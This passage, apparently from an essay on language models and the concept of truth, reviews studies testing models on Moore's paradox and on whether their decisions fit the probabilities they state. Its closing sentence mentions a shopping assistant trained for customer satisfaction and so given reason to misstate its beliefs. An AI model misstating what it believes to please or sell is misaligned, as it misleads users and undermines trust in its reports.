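The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though this may well be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents themselves as believing it, and then denies that they do. The sentence is therefore a good test of whether a model distinguishes the content of a claim from what a speaker does by asserting it.

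Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, K2-Horizon and Claude families with 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". They asked whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say each of these:

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

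Overall, the models accepted the sentence about belief less often than the ordinary sentence but more often than the contradiction, as people do. So they don't treat "I don't believe that" as equivalent to "that isn't so". A speaker who took "true" to mean "what I believe" would find the sentence about belief contradictory too.

Zheng and colleagues then had Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet in class before adding "but I don't believe that". Robin is no longer vouching for the claim, so the remark makes sense. This change raised the models' acceptance of the remark by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting alone doesn't explain the increase, since it raised acceptance of the ordinary sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that",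 without having read "It's my turn" from the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

This supports Dummett's point that truth involves more than sorting sentences, at least insofar as the models respond to what a speaker commits to. But the commitment concerns sincerity, which Price's Mo'ans also care about, so a model could pass this test without having the truth norm.

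It is also unclear how the models reached their verdicts. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which of these situations she was probably in, given what she had said. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false, like someone who has read a glass skywalk's inspection report and still expects the glass to break. Most of the models predicted that Robin would deny the claim, which suggests that they predict what speakers will say from their beliefs, even when the evidence those speakers have points the other way. They also predicted that she would not use Moore's sentence. Yet when told that she had used it, they treated this situation as a possible explanation.

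With reasoning switched on, such mismatches occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where a model had ruled out Moore's sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of thinking through what a speaker would do. In the reasoning they examined, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89 per cent of the time.

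The mismatch is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because people can often explain a remark they would never have predicted. Mentioning Moore doesn't show a lack of understanding either, since a philosophy student would do the same. But philosophers have long discussed the exception for reading the sentence aloud, so a model could have learned that from text too. Tests with norms that nobody has written about would help show whether models can work out such exceptions themselves.

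### Acting on what one calls true

If calling a claim true commits a speaker to relying on it, as Brandom's pragmatists held, a model that calls a claim true should also act on it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' decisions fit the probabilities they state. The cases involved patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

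For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Some asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b are fixed for each prompt. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. With highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Weaker models did much worse.

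The most capable models were also less likely than weaker ones to contradict themselves openly, for example by calling an event 60 per cent likely and then turning down a bet on it that pays two to one. Such a bet is worth taking on anything more than one-third likely, so a model that turns it down isn't relying on what it has just said.

These results suggest that capable models have something like beliefs, which guide both what they say and what they choose. The results don't show that the models understand "true", because a much simpler system could pass the same tests. For example, if a hospital formula calculates a risk score from a patient's age and blood tests, and uses that score for every recommendation, its recommendations will always be consistent with its scores.

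The prompts also gave the models little reason to misstate their beliefs, whereas Liang and colleagues gave their shopping assistant one by training it for customer satisfaction. A model's claims may therefore predict its decisions well when it is estimating a patient's risk but poorly when it is trying to sell something.
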